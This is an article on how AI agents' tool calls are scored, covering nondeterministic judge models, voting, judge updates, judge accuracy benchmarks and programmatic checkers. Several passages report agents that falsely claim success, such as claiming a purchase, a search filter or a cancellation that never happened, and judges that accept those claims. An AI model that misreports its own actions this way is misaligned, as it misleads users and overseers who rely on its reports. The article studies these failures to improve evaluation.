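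The remaining variation comes from rounding. Computers store most numbers with limited precision, so the order in which they are added can change the result. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* shows that (0.1 + 10<sup>20</sup>) − 10<sup>20</sup> gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, while 0.1 + (10<sup>20</sup> − 10<sup>20</sup>) gives 0.1.

A shared server processes requests from many users together in batches. The size of the batch affects how the server splits up its sums, and so how it rounds them. The rounding differences are tiny, but they can change which of two almost equally likely tokens ranks first, and so change the text that follows. A developer's request can therefore get a different answer because other people are using the server more heavily.

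Thinking Machines Lab sent the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". When the lab changed the software so that batch size no longer affected the order of the sums, all 1,000 responses were identical. In a separate test, the modified software took 42 seconds for a job that normally took 26.

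Different hardware can have the same effect. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran models at temperature zero on 12 combinations of chip type, chip count and batch size. One small reasoning model's accuracy on a mathematics competition had a standard deviation of 9 points with the common 16-bit number format BF16, and zero with 32-bit numbers. The 9 points is an extreme case, since the standard deviation in BF16 was only about 1 point on a larger set of mathematics problems. Models that reason at length were generally less stable, because a long text has more places to diverge. A judge that reasons before its verdict may have the same problem.

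Rounding should matter most for borderline runs. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that it noticeably changes token probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8 but has a negligible effect near 0 or 1. If a judge gives "pass" a probability of 99%, a rounding error is unlikely to produce a fail. Setting a random seed doesn't remove rounding differences because, as *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains, a seed fixes only the random choice of tokens, not the arithmetic behind their probabilities.

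### New wording and new versions

A developer may also reword the judge's instructions without meaning to change the standard. Yagubyan wrote a second prompt with the same meaning and tried it with both judges on ten pairs of answers. The majority verdict changed in 5 of 20 cases, though some of these changes may be due to chance because the sample is small and the pairs were close. LiveMCPBench in effect rewrites part of its instructions for each run, since it generates new key points each time.

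Replacing the judge with a newer version can change verdicts much more than repeating the evaluation with the same judge. In *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, Jizhou Guo (2026) had AI models review papers submitted to a machine learning conference. Of 183 randomly chosen papers, the share that Claude Opus 5.5 rated worth accepting was 52 percentage points lower than the share for Opus 4.6. Repeating the reviews with the same version changed the decision on at most five of 24 sampled papers.

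The two versions ranked papers fairly similarly, with a correlation of 0.73 on a separate set of 57, but their thresholds differed greatly, and a pass rate depends on the threshold. Paper reviews aren't agent runs, but StableToolBench's ranking of agents also changed when a newer GPT-4 Turbo became the judge.

Updates to judge models don't consistently make them stricter or better. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) examined five updates to essay-grading models. Agreement with human scores rose after two, fell after two and didn't clearly change after one. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, found that an update to the Qwen model made it more lenient towards research proposals. More seriously, the updated Mistral-Small gave 93% of the proposals the same score, despite writing specific comments on each, and 59% of the top-30% selection changed.

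Developers may not know that the judge model has been updated. Providers often offer a model under a general name that they can later reuse for a newer version. A dated version is safer but may still change. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) repeated an experiment with a dated version of GPT-4o as the judge. An effect that averaged 1.18 over eight runs in May 2026 was exactly zero in all eight runs in June. The paper attributes this to a silent update, but this is a single case, and exact zeros in every run could also come from a fault elsewhere in the system.

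Providers also retire old models. After that, nobody can repeat the original evaluation or score a new agent with the same judge.

### What voting can and can't fix

How much a majority vote like ToolEval's helps depends on whether the judge's errors are independent. If they are, and the judge is right with probability *p* each time, a majority of five is right with probability

*p*<sup>5</sup> + 5*p*<sup>4</sup>(1 − *p*) + 10*p*<sup>3</sup>(1 − *p*)<sup>2</sup>.

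The formula gives 81% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, which has 68% accuracy on answers. But 68% is an average over different runs, and the benefit of voting depends on how the errors are distributed among those runs. Three invented judges illustrate this.

| Judge | One vote | Five votes | Very many votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right 68% of the time on every run | 68% | 81% | 100% |
| Always right on 68% of runs, always wrong on the rest | 68% | 68% | 68% |
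| Always right on half the runs, right 36% of the time on the rest | 68% | 63% | 50% |

Voting makes the judge's most common verdict on each run more likely to be the final one, whether or not it is correct. On half the runs, the third judge is wrong more often than not, so extra votes make it less likely to reach the correct verdict by luck.

Judge models seem to repeat many of their mistakes. When Haldar and Hockenmaier's judges checked summaries for factual errors, the majority of three verdicts was only 1.2 to 2.5 percentage points more accurate than a single verdict. Qwen 3's accuracy rose from 79.4% to 80.6%, but it would have risen to about 89% if its errors had been independent.

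Each additional vote also tends to help less than the one before. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) found this in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, where judges checked whether agents' research reports and coding trajectories met specific requirements. Yagubyan calculated that it takes 11 votes to match the majority of 50 votes 95% of the time. That number is a useful guide to making verdicts repeatable, but the majority of 50 may itself be wrong.

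A panel of different judge models can be little more accurate than a single judge, because the models often make the same mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Individually, they were right about 68% of the time. If their errors had been independent, a majority vote would have been right about 94% of the time. It was actually right 72% of the time, about the same as the best single judge (71.8%).

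Kohli estimated how many independent judges the panel was worth with the formula

*n*<sub>eff</sub> = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*),

where *k* is the number of judges and *φ* is the average correlation between their errors. With *k* = 9 and *φ* = 0.391, the answer is about 2.2. Even an unlimited number of judges with the same correlation would be worth only 1/*φ*, or about 2.6.

Stronger judges aren't necessarily more independent. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), highly accurate frontier models made the same error 7.7 times as often as expected by chance. The best panels combined frontier models with open-weight ones, whose parameters anyone can download.

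### Splitting the variance

A developer can separate the agent's variation from the judge's by storing several trajectories for each task and having the judge score each one several times. Variation in the scores for a single trajectory comes from the judge. After subtracting the judge's share, the developer can attribute the variation between trajectories for the same task to the agent and its tools. The remaining variation is between tasks.

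*CyclicJudge* (2026) gives a formula for how these sources add up. For *n* tasks, *m* runs per task and *K* judges drawn from a pool of *K*<sub>tot</sub>, the variance of the average score is

σ²<sub>task</sub>/*n* + σ²<sub>agent</sub>/(*nm*) + σ²<sub>noise</sub>/(*nmK*) + (σ²<sub>judge</sub>/*K*) × (*K*<sub>tot</sub> − *K*)/(*K*<sub>tot</sub> − 1).

More runs per task reduce the second and third terms but not the first, so rerunning 95 tasks can't show how the agent would do on other tasks. The last term, the judges' bias, equals σ²<sub>judge</sub> when there is a single judge, however many tasks and runs there are. The formula measures each judge's bias relative to the average of the pool, so it leaves out any mistake that all the judges share.

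*Vibe Code Bench* (2026), which has models build web applications, compared how much scores varied when a model rebuilt an application with how much they varied when the evaluator rescored the same one. Three models each built six applications five times, and the benchmark's evaluator then scored a fixed set of the finished applications five times. Rebuilding accounted for 92.5% of the variance for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 92.1% for GPT-5.2 and 73.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and rescoring accounted for the rest. The rebuilding shares are probably a little too high, because scores for rebuilt applications also include the evaluator's noise. Subtracting that noise would lower Claude's share to about 64%.

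Much of the variance on other benchmarks also came from the agent. In *EVA-Bench* (2026), which tests voice agents, differences between repeated attempts made up 40% to 80% of the variance in judge-graded scores. *AgentLens* (2026) ran one coding agent five times and found that 16 of 32 test cases passed a formal check on some runs and failed it on others. But *The Verification Horizon* (2026) found that when Qwen3.7 Max built websites, the judge was the main obstacle to repeatable scores. The agent therefore probably caused a good part of the spread on LiveMCPBench, but its share varies too much between studies to estimate it there.

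A judge that gives similar results each time it scores the same runs isn't necessarily right. A judge that passed every run would have a spread of zero. StableToolBench reports a spread of about one point, which covers only repeated judging of the same runs. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), LLaMA-3-8B repeated its scores exactly 97.3% of the time, compared with 92.3% for Qwen2.5-7B, but LLaMA's scores agreed less with human scores than Qwen's did.

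A stable average can also hide many unstable verdicts, because changes in opposite directions cancel out. If verdicts change independently across tasks, two rejudgings of a 765-task benchmark could disagree on about 15% of the tasks even though the score has a standard deviation of only about one percentage point.

### What to store and report

Stored trajectories make most of these checks possible. They should include the tools' outputs, since a live tool may return something different later. If a provider retires the judge, the developer can rescore every agent's old runs with its replacement instead of comparing scores from two judges. Periodically rescoring a fixed sample can also reveal an unannounced change to the judge.

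The developer should record the judge's exact version, settings and instructions, and keep the grading criteria fixed. A provider can't update or withdraw an open-weight judge that runs on the developer's own hardware. Such a judge can also use software that removes the effect of batch size, such as the system described in LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025). Zhang and Yang recommend making about 200 test calls on examples of known quality before changing judges, to see whether the new judge is only stricter or more lenient, ranks the examples differently, or fails to distinguish between them.

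Bjarnason and colleagues recommend running each task several times and calculating in advance how many runs are needed to detect the expected difference. If two agents each varied as much as MiniMax-M2.7 did on LiveMCPBench, the difference between their scores would have a 95% margin of error of about 15 points with one run each. Five runs each would reduce it to about 7 points, and 25 runs each to about 3. These margins apply only to the same tasks and the same judge. A margin for new tasks must also include the variation between tasks, and measuring how often the judge is wrong requires comparing its verdicts with human labels or another trusted check.

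## How accurately judge models check tool calls

Researchers have measured how often judge models are wrong by comparing their verdicts with human labels, programmatic checkers and deliberately broken runs. The judges' accuracy depended heavily on the evidence they were given.

### What the judge can see

To check whether an agent made a requested bank transfer, a judge model needs the actual tool calls and the tools' replies, or the account balances afterwards. No judge, however capable, can tell from only the user's request and the agent's final reply. Adding the agent's own account of its actions doesn't solve this, since an agent that reports a transfer it never made can also describe making it.

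*trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) tested how accurately judge models check tool calls, using runs from a simulated customer-support desk. A script handled refund requests correctly, and a program then inserted a single mistake into copies of those runs, such as skipping the eligibility check or refunding the wrong amount. In 200 of the 300 faulty runs, the final reply was identical to that of the correct run.

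A judge that read only the request and the reply, built on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, still flagged 34% to 76% of those faults, depending on their type. That looks like partial success, but it flagged the matching correct runs just as often. Mohammadi therefore measures

paired discrimination = share of faulty runs flagged − share of their correct originals flagged.

This is *s* + *c* − 1 from the judge-error formula, the factor by which a judge shrinks the gap between two agents. The table shows it for the 200 faults, with the same judge model throughout.

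| Evidence | Instruction | Paired discrimination |
|---|---|---|
| Reply only | Judge the reply | 0 |
| Reply only | Check each step | About 0 |
| Every step | Judge the reply | 0.69 |
| Every step | Check each step | 1.00 |

The judge detected none of these faults without the steps, and it detected all of them only when it was also given the right instruction. With both, it raised no false alarms on 100 correct runs, but its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 3.6%.

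Even this judge rarely compared the reply with the steps. Mohammadi added an invented promise to the reply in 50 otherwise correct runs, and the judge flagged nine. Eight of those nine contained the same sentence about a voucher. In one run, the agent claimed to have cancelled a subscription that did not appear in any tool output, and the judge passed it with a stated confidence of 92%.

Real failures may also be harder to catch than inserted ones. When the Qwen model was the agent, 13 of its 60 runs broke a rule or ended in the wrong outcome, and the step-checking judge flagged only 6 of those 13. The same judge had caught 44 of the 50 runs that Mohammadi deliberately cut short, a failure of the same general type.

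### AgentJudgeBench

Verma and colleagues compared judges with a programmatic checker on a much larger scale. Their benchmark, AgentJudgeBench, has 3,808 synthetic tasks from 15 business domains. Each task gives the agent a request and 8 to 19 tools, and the reference answer is a sequence of two to five calls. Every request comes in easy, medium and hard versions. The harder versions are vaguer but have the same reference answer.

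Five agents, from the small SmolLM3-3B to GPT-5.4, wrote tool calls without running them. Six judges then scored the calls in 321,648 evaluations, each done once with the reference in the prompt and once without. The checker and the judges each gave four scores.

| Score | How the checker computes it |
|---|---|
| Tool selection | 1 − (missing tools + unneeded tools) / tools in the reference, with a minimum of 0 |
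| Argument structure | For each call, 1 if the argument names match, 0.5 if there are extra ones, 0 if any are missing, then averaged |
| Order | Share of positions in the reference where the agent called the same tool |
| Coverage | Share of the reference's tools that the agent called |

Judges could give only 0, 0.5 or 1 for each score. Agreement is 100% minus the average distance between the judge's score and the checker's.

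None of the four scores depends on argument values, and the prompt forbids judges from assessing those values. The checker would give full marks to a transfer of $1,000 instead of $100, or to one in the wrong direction. AST matching would reject both calls. AgentJudgeBench therefore doesn't measure whether a judge would detect the most dangerous mistakes in a bank transfer.

Agreement fell as requests became vaguer. Without a reference, average agreement across all agents and judges fell from 90.5% on easy requests to 78.6% on hard ones. With a reference, it fell from 88.9% to 80.9%. The drop was about 1.5 times as large without the reference.

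### A judge that always gives full marks

Verma and colleagues report that all six judges, regardless of size, scored between 77% and 82% on hard requests without a reference. They call this a structural ceiling, but scores for some agents fall outside that range, and a judge that never read the calls could score close to it.

If a judge gives every run full marks and the checker scores a run at 0.8, the judge is off by 0.2 and gets 80% agreement. Over many runs, its agreement equals the agent's average score. Verma and colleagues say that an independent judge would get 50% agreement in expectation, which is a far easier standard to beat. The table compares the judges with the full-marks judge on hard requests.

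| Agent | Six judges, no reference | Average, no reference | Average, with reference | Always full marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 83.3–84.6% | 84.2% | 84.6% | 84.5% |
| Qwen3 32B | 81.1–81.7% | 81.4% | 82.3% | 80.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 78.4–81.2% | 79.6% | 80.1% | 72.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 75.9–79.0% | 77.2% | 81.4% | 74.4% |
| SmolLM3 3B | 69.0–73.3% | 70.6% | 76.2% | 65.5% |

All six judges fall within the 77–82% band for only two agents, Qwen3 32B and GPT-5.4. They are all above the band for Llama 3.3 70B and below it for SmolLM3.

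The last column is approximate because the agents' average scores give equal weight to six types of task that aren't equally common, which could shift a figure by about 1.5 points. Within that margin, judges without a reference did no better than automatic full marks on Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3 32B, but they did about five to seven points better on GPT-5.4 and SmolLM3.

The same baseline largely explains the fall in agreement. Always giving full marks would have agreed with the checker 88.9% of the time on easy requests and 75.5% on hard ones, a larger drop than the judges had. Agents make more mistakes when requests are vague, so a judge that gives full marks too readily is wrong more often, even if vague requests are no harder for it to assess.

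Verma and colleagues encouraged lenient scoring by instructing judges to default to 1.0 unless they found a clear violation. With a default of 0.5, agreement on hard requests without a reference rose by 5.6 points for SmolLM3 and 4.1 for Llama 3.1 8B, but by no more than one point for the other three agents.

The scoring scale can also penalize a judge for catching a mistake. If an agent gets four of five steps in the right place, the checker gives it 0.8 for order. A judge that notices the error and gives 0.5 is off by 0.3, while a judge that misses it and gives 1 is off by 0.2. So the judges may have caught more errors than their agreement figures suggest. A better test would measure how often each judge flagged calls with errors and how often it flagged correct ones, as Mohammadi's did.

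### How good was the checker?

Agreement with a checker is less informative when the checker makes mistakes. Verma and colleagues had people review the checker's scores on 120 hard tasks, with one annotator per task. The annotators agreed with 92.7% of the 480 scores, but only 82.5% of those for argument structure. In most of the disputed cases, the agent had included an extra argument that the tool's schema allowed. The annotators saw the checker's score before deciding whether they agreed, which may have made them more likely to accept it.

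Order scores are also sometimes too strict. In one task, the agent had to decide whether a purchase was unusual by analysing its amount and its timing, then combining the results. It did the two analyses in the opposite order from the reference, which doesn't affect the answer. The checker gave it 0.33 for order, while the judge gave it 1.

Verma and colleagues also used the annotators' corrections to find out which judge agreed best with people, and concluded that it was GPT-OSS-120B. However, their agreement figures are inconsistent. Changing 35 of 480 scores can lower a judge's agreement by at most 7.3 points, yet the published agreement of four judges falls by 7.5 to 10.2 points. Their conclusion about GPT-OSS-120B is therefore unreliable until the calculation is corrected.

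### When a reference makes the judge worse

Judges don't always agree more with the checker when they are given the reference it uses. The reference raised QwQ-32B's agreement by 3.5 points on average across the four open-weight agents, but lowered GPT-5.4's by 1.5 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro's by 3.9. The drops were mostly in the order score, where Gemini's agreement fell from 80.4% to 64.2%.

Verma and colleagues attribute this to anchoring, meaning that the judge relies on the reference instead of assessing the calls itself. They describe judges marking down harmless differences in order and giving too much credit to plans that partly resembled the reference. In one example, a user asked about bacterial growth in a cheese, a safe storage temperature and the cheese's shelf life at that temperature, but the agent left out the shelf-life step. With the reference, Gemini gave the plan full marks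 for order because the steps it included were in a logical sequence. Without the reference, Gemini gave it 0.5, but cited a repeated call instead of the missing one.

Verma and colleagues tested for anchoring by replacing the reference with one from a different task. The table shows agreement on Llama 3.3 70B's calls.

| Judge | Request | No reference | Correct reference | Wrong reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
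| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Easy | 95.7% | 90.7% | 92.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Medium | 92.1% | 86.4% | 86.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Hard | 84.6% | 78.9% | 78.9% |
| QwQ-32B | Easy | 95.6% | 96.6% | 95.5% |
| QwQ-32B | Medium | 92.0% | 92.3% | 92.0% |
| QwQ-32B | Hard | 84.4% | 84.6% | 84.6% |

When given a wrong reference, Gemini did about as badly as with the right one, and QwQ scored about the same as with no reference. Verma and colleagues conclude that Gemini anchors to any reference, whatever it contains.

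But if Gemini had closely compared the calls with a reference for an unrelated task, almost none of the tools would have matched and its agreement should have collapsed. It seems more likely that something else about the prompt changed Gemini's verdicts. Under the prompt without a reference, judges are supposed to accept any tool that plausibly helps, whereas under the one with a reference they check whether the required tools are present. The wrong-reference test doesn't separate the effect of these instructions from the effect of the reference. It also covers only one agent and two judges, and several of its correct-reference figures are lower than those in the main results (78.9% against 82.2% for Gemini on hard requests).

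A developer should still check whether a reference helps a particular judge before relying on it. A simple test is to supply a wrong reference and see whether the verdicts change as they should.

### Settings and panels

Changing the judge's settings made little difference. Having the judge reason before its verdict hardly mattered, and rubrics helped unevenly. Varying the temperature between 0.3 and 1.0 changed agreement by at most 0.6 points for the two judges tested, although individual verdicts may have varied more than the averages.

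A panel of all six judges did no better than the best single judge. On hard requests without a reference, the panel agreed with the checker 79.5% of the time and GPT-5.4 alone 79.8%. The judges gave identical scores 92.6% of the time on these requests, but much of this came from their shared tendency to award full marks. Prometheus-2, a model trained specifically to evaluate text, agreed with the checker only 58% to 62% of the time on these requests. Awarding full marks automatically would have agreed more often for every agent.

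### Judging longer runs

AgentJudgeBench's agents never received replies from their tools, so its judges didn't have to follow long runs. *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) covers 1,302 runs by four agents on websites, with tasks such as buying a product or updating a schedule. Experts labelled each run as a success or a failure, and 12 judge models did the same.

No judge had a precision above 70%, so at least 30% of the runs that each judge passed were failures. GPT-4o with a text outline of the final web page had the highest precision, at 69.8%, and recognised 83.1% of the true successes. The benchmarks' own rule-based checks had a higher precision of 83.8% but recognised only 55.9% of successes.

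A judge's precision depends partly on how often agents succeed, so it differs from the share of failures that the judge passes. The table estimates that share for the GPT-4o judge from the published precision and success rates, averaged over the agents on each benchmark.

| Benchmark | True success rate | Judge's pass rate | Precision | Failures passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | 38% | 49% | 70% | 23% |
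| VisualWebArena | 29% | 39% | 63% | 20% |
| WorkArena++ | 15% | 13% | 63% | 6% |

The judge passed few of the failed runs on WorkArena++, but true successes were so rare that 37% of the runs it passed were failures. A developer who wants to train an agent on successful runs would care more about precision. The share of failures passed matters more when comparing agents, especially if it differs between them.

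On WebArena, the judge ranked GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-VL in the opposite order from experts. Experts put GPT-4o's success rate at 42.3% and Qwen2.5-VL's at 33.3%, but the judge gave them 50.0% and 52.6%. To reach 52.6%, the judge must have passed at least 29% of the Qwen2.5-VL runs that experts had marked as failures.

Showing GPT-4o mini the final page raised its precision from 60.7% to only 61.5% with the text outline and 64.5% with a screenshot. The outline also raised the share of true successes it recognised from 73.9% to 86.1%. But a web page shows only part of the environment state. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) lists changes that a screenshot doesn't show, such as an item deleted from a database, among the reasons why judges mark successful runs as failures.

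Judge models also made errors that missing evidence does not explain. In one of Lù and colleagues' examples, the user asked an agent to buy cereal. The agent only put it in the cart, but the judge described it as purchased. In another, an agent failed several times to apply a search filter and then wrote that it had succeeded, and the judge repeated the claim.

The judges in that study are old, but newer models made similar mistakes. Advani gave five judges, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, about 200 tau2-bench runs in which the agent had either succeeded or falsely claimed success. Advani scored the judges by AUROC, the probability that a judge rates a random false success as more likely to have failed than a random true success. A score of 0.5 is chance, and 1 is perfect.

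The best result was 0.64, for Claude Sonnet 4.5 without the agent's closing message. Claude scored 0.632 when given the full task specification, so the extra information didn't make it an accurate judge. If a developer used the best judge to select 10% of runs for human review, those runs would include 13% of the false successes, hardly more than the 10% expected from a random selection. A simple classifier trained on word frequencies in labelled runs would find 72%, though it did much worse when Advani trained it on airline tasks and tested it on retail ones, or the reverse.

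These judges often treated confident language as evidence of success. They rated failed runs as more likely to be failures when the agent admitted failing, so 0.64 understates how well they would do on all failed runs. It is a fair measure of how they handle the failures users are least likely to notice.

Advani's other test, on the AppWorld benchmark, is weaker evidence. The best judge scored 0.54, but it had to distinguish runs where the agent falsely claimed success from runs where it admitted failure. Both kinds of run had failed, so a judge that correctly rejected all of them could also have scored about 0.5.

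### When judges do well

Judge models have been most accurate when the task is to find information and they can compare the agent's answer with a trustworthy one. Guo, Xu and colleagues, in *MCP-AgentBench* (2026), gave o3-mini the question, a reference answer and the agent's final answer. Its verdict matched the majority of three experts on 55 of 60 answers (92%), with a 95% confidence interval of about 82% to 96%. The benchmark uses only tools that store nothing between tasks, so the judge didn't have to determine whether a database had changed.

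That sample may have been easier than usual. Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance, was 0.734. Together with 92% raw agreement, this implies that about 80% of the sampled answers got one verdict, either pass or fail, although the agent that wrote them passed only about half of the full benchmark.

In *LiveMCP-101*, Yin, Shen and colleagues (2025) tested agents on tools that return live data, so they kept the reference answer current by running a second agent at the same time. The second agent followed a plan that people had checked, and the judge, GPT-4.1, compared the two agents' results. On 30 tasks, the kappa between the judge's scores and experts' scores was above 0.85 for each of six agents when scoring results, and above 0.78 when scoring trajectories. This version of kappa gives partial credit for near misses on a five-point scale, so it isn't directly comparable with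 the earlier 0.734.

Specific questions help a judge when there is no reference answer. Cao and colleagues had a judge look for named types of error, such as unnecessary calls and made-up policies, and a hand check of 150 verdicts found 89.3% of them correct. Mohammadi's judge was most accurate when it had to check every step against a written procedure. Both judges could point to evidence in the trajectory, such as a missing eligibility check, instead of relying on an overall impression of the run.

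For the bank, this suggests giving the judge the bank's rules, every call with the tool's reply, and the balances before and after. *AJ-Bench* (2026) goes further and tests judges that can inspect the environment themselves. The bank could also ask the judge separately whether each claim in the agent's reply matches the evidence it was given, since Mohammadi's judge missed most invented promises when it checked everything at once. Mohammadi didn't test a separate check, so the bank would have to test it on its own runs, for example by adding a false claim or a wrong amount to some correct runs and comparing how often the judge flags the altered and original versions.

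## Scoring by matching, execution and final state

A programmatic checker can compare the agent's calls with a reference, run the calls and compare their results, or check the environment's final state. For the bank transfer, a few lines of code can confirm that checking holds $400 and savings $300.

### Why a program can check a tool call

The argument for programmatic checkers rests on the premise that a tool call has a formal meaning, because the software that receives it acts only on the function name and argument values. *Switchcraft* (Agarwal, Namyar and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that has to buy 150 shares at $457.23. If it passes "Sell" instead of "Buy", it does the opposite of what the user wants, and if it passes 1,500 instead of 150, it commits ten times as much money. A program can catch both mistakes by comparing the values with the correct ones. The checker's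 rules have to allow for harmless differences, such as "IL" for "Illinois".

The argument also assumes that designers can state in advance much of what makes a run right. For the transfer, they can work out the required balances from the request and the opening balances. Harder tasks take more care to specify. In *τ-bench*, Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) wrote the instructions for simulated customers so that only one final database was possible. If an instruction didn't mention how the customer wanted to pay, the customer might answer differently in each run, which would change the correct result. To find such gaps, they ran each retail task more than 40 times with GPT-4 Turbo and inspected the tasks with few or no successes.

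*MCP-Atlas* (2026) reports that the cost of writing tasks and custom checkers by hand has kept the rigorous benchmarks for the Model Context Protocol below 250 tasks. With 250 tasks, a score of 50% has a margin of error of about 6 points, so even a benchmark with excellent scoring can fail to separate two similar agents.

A code-based checker applies the same rule every time, so any change in a score comes from the agent, its tools or the simulated customer. Agarwal and colleagues ran a set of models 20 times on the same requests and found that 78% to 90% of each model's outcomes never changed. Their checker used fixed rules, so they could attribute the changes in the rest to the models' outputs without correcting for noise from a judge model.

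The last premise is that people can trace a disputed score to a rule and correct the rule. A checker can show that the expected amount was 100 and the actual amount was 1,000. If the rule is wrong, the developer can fix it and rescore every stored run. The latest release of tau2-bench includes more than 75 fixes to its airline and retail tasks, according to *MAD-OPD* (2026). Scores from before and after the fixes aren't comparable, but anyone can see what changed. With a judge model, rewording the instructions to correct one verdict may change others unpredictably.

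The rule itself can still be wrong, in which case it produces the same wrong result every time. How much a checker can detect depends on which facts about the run its rules cover.

### AST matching

Patil and colleagues developed AST matching for the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL) because it scales to thousands of functions. The method doesn't require running the calls, which is often impossible. Agarwal and colleagues used it on requests that involved thousands of different APIs, many of them private.

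An abstract syntax tree represents code by its structure. For a tool call, the function's name is at the top and each argument is a branch, so the order of named arguments no longer matters. The checker works through these steps:

1. Parse the model's output into a function name and arguments.
2. Compare the function name with the reference.
3. Check that every required argument is present and that the model hasn't invented any.
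4. Check that each value has the right type, such as text or a number.
5. Check that each value is on the list of permitted values for that argument.

The call scores 1 if it passes every step and 0 otherwise. For the bank transfer, the three lists have one entry each: "checking", "savings" and 100. A weather tool's list for a state could have two entries, "Illinois" and "IL".

| Call | Function name | Argument names | Values | Score |
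|---|---|---|---|---|
| `transfer(amount=100, to=savings, from=checking)` | Correct | Correct | Correct | 1 |
| `transfer(from=savings, to=checking, amount=100)` | Correct | Correct | Both accounts wrong | 0 |
| `transfer(from=checking, to=savings, amount=1000)` | Correct | Correct | Amount wrong | 0 |

AST matching also rejects the transfer of −100 dollars, which ROUGE couldn't distinguish from the reference.

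BFCL has four main kinds of single-turn task. *Looped Language Models Improve Compositional Tool Calling* (2026) explains that "multiple" tasks offer several functions but need only one call, whereas "parallel" tasks need several independent calls. "Parallel-multiple" tasks combine the two, and "simple" tasks have one function and one call. If a request asks for the weather in Palo Alto and Paris, the agent may look up either city first, so the checker matches each reference call to one of the agent's calls in any order and requires the number of calls to be the same. The duplicate transfer fails because its second call has no reference call left to match.

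A simpler way to ignore order is to sort both lists of calls before comparing them. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) does this, except where a task's reference is marked as order-dependent. It uses the resulting 1 or 0 both as a score and as a reward for training models. A checker that runs in a fraction of a second is especially useful for training, which can require a very large number of verdicts.

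Current models do well on these tasks. In Agarwal and colleagues' tests, which used BFCL's own checker, GPT-5.3-chat scored 84.1% on 2,351 of the benchmark's single-turn tasks. *Awakening the Sleeping Agent* (2026) reports that Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model, scored 95.8% on simple Python calls and 91.5% on parallel-multiple ones, so the Python tasks leave little room to distinguish stronger models. Qwen3-32B scored only 62% on simple Java calls, so some of the benchmark is harder.

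AST matching can detect a wrong function, a missing argument or a wrong value, but it can't show whether the call would work. If the customer had closed the savings account yesterday, the reference call would still score 1. AST matching also requires the designers to know the right values beforehand. When an argument comes from an earlier tool's output or is text that could be worded in many ways, *CallNavi, A Challenge and Empirical Study on LLM Function Calling and Routing* (2025) puts a placeholder in the reference. The checker can then confirm that the argument is there but not that its value is right.

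### Running the call and comparing results

An execution check runs the agent's call and compares the result with that of the reference call. Inspect Evals' *BFCL*, a version of the benchmark for another evaluation package, includes a task about a die that lands on six 60% of the time. The user asks for the chance of exactly five sixes in 20 rolls. The reference call is `calc_binomial_probability(n=20, k=5, p=0.6)`, which returns about 0.0013.

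An agent could also count the rolls that aren't sixes. Exactly five sixes means exactly 15 other rolls, each with a probability of 40%, so `k=15, p=0.4` gives the same answer. AST matching would reject this call unless the designers had permitted it. An execution check can accept it if the comparison tolerates a rounding difference in the last digit.

Execution checks can also pass a wrong call that returns the right result. If two bank accounts each hold $350, an agent that looks up the wrong one still gets the right number. Execution checks are least informative for calls that change data, because the tool may return only a confirmation.

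Execution reliably identifies calls that fail outright. *APIGen* (Liu, Hoang and colleagues, 2024) used it to filter training data. Four models each wrote 40,000 requests with matching tool calls, and *APIGen* discarded those that were badly formatted or failed when run. Of those written by the weakest model, DeepSeek-Coder-33B, 15,496 failed at execution.

A language model then checked whether the calls that ran had fulfilled the request. It rejected 6% of those from the best model, DeepSeek-V2-Chat, and 34% of those from Mixtral-8x7B. These percentages include requests that no call could have fulfilled, and the checking model surely made mistakes. Still, enough calls ran but were wrong that an execution check needs a reference result, not just the absence of an error.

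### Comparing final states

State comparison looks at the data after the run instead of at the calls. In tau-bench, each task has a list of the database changes that a correct agent would make. The benchmark applies these changes to a fresh copy of the database to get the required state, then compares it with the state that the agent left. Some tasks also require certain information in the agent's replies. The score is

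*r* = *r*<sub>action</sub> × *r*<sub>output</sub>,

where *r*<sub>action</sub> is 1 if the two databases are identical, *r*<sub>output</sub> is 1 if the replies contain all the required text, and each is otherwise 0.

In one of Yao and colleagues' tasks, a customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange two other items. If only one of these is possible, the customer prefers whichever saves more money but wants to hear both figures. The agent passes if its only change to the database is the return of the bottle and its replies include "54.04" and "41.64". It may look up whatever it likes and word its replies however it likes. (API-Bank had also checked database changes, but call by call.)

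Of the six bank runs described at the start, the ones with no transfer, the wrong amount and a duplicate transfer fail both state comparison and AST matching. The split transfer fails AST matching because neither payment matches the reference call, but it fails state comparison only if the database includes the transaction history.

Yao and colleagues acknowledge that a score of 1 doesn't guarantee success, because the agent may have broken a rule along the way. Cao and colleagues later counted such violations.

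*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) added a telecom domain in which the simulated customer also has tools. The agent can enable roaming from the company's side, but only the customer can turn off airplane mode on the phone. The final state therefore depends on whether the agent gives the customer workable instructions.

Tasks in tau2-bench can use five kinds of check:

- whether the final database matches the required one
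- whether particular conditions hold in the final state
- whether the agent communicated the required information
- whether the required tool calls appear in the trajectory
- whether a statement in ordinary language is true of the conversation, such as that the agent diagnosed the cause of the problem

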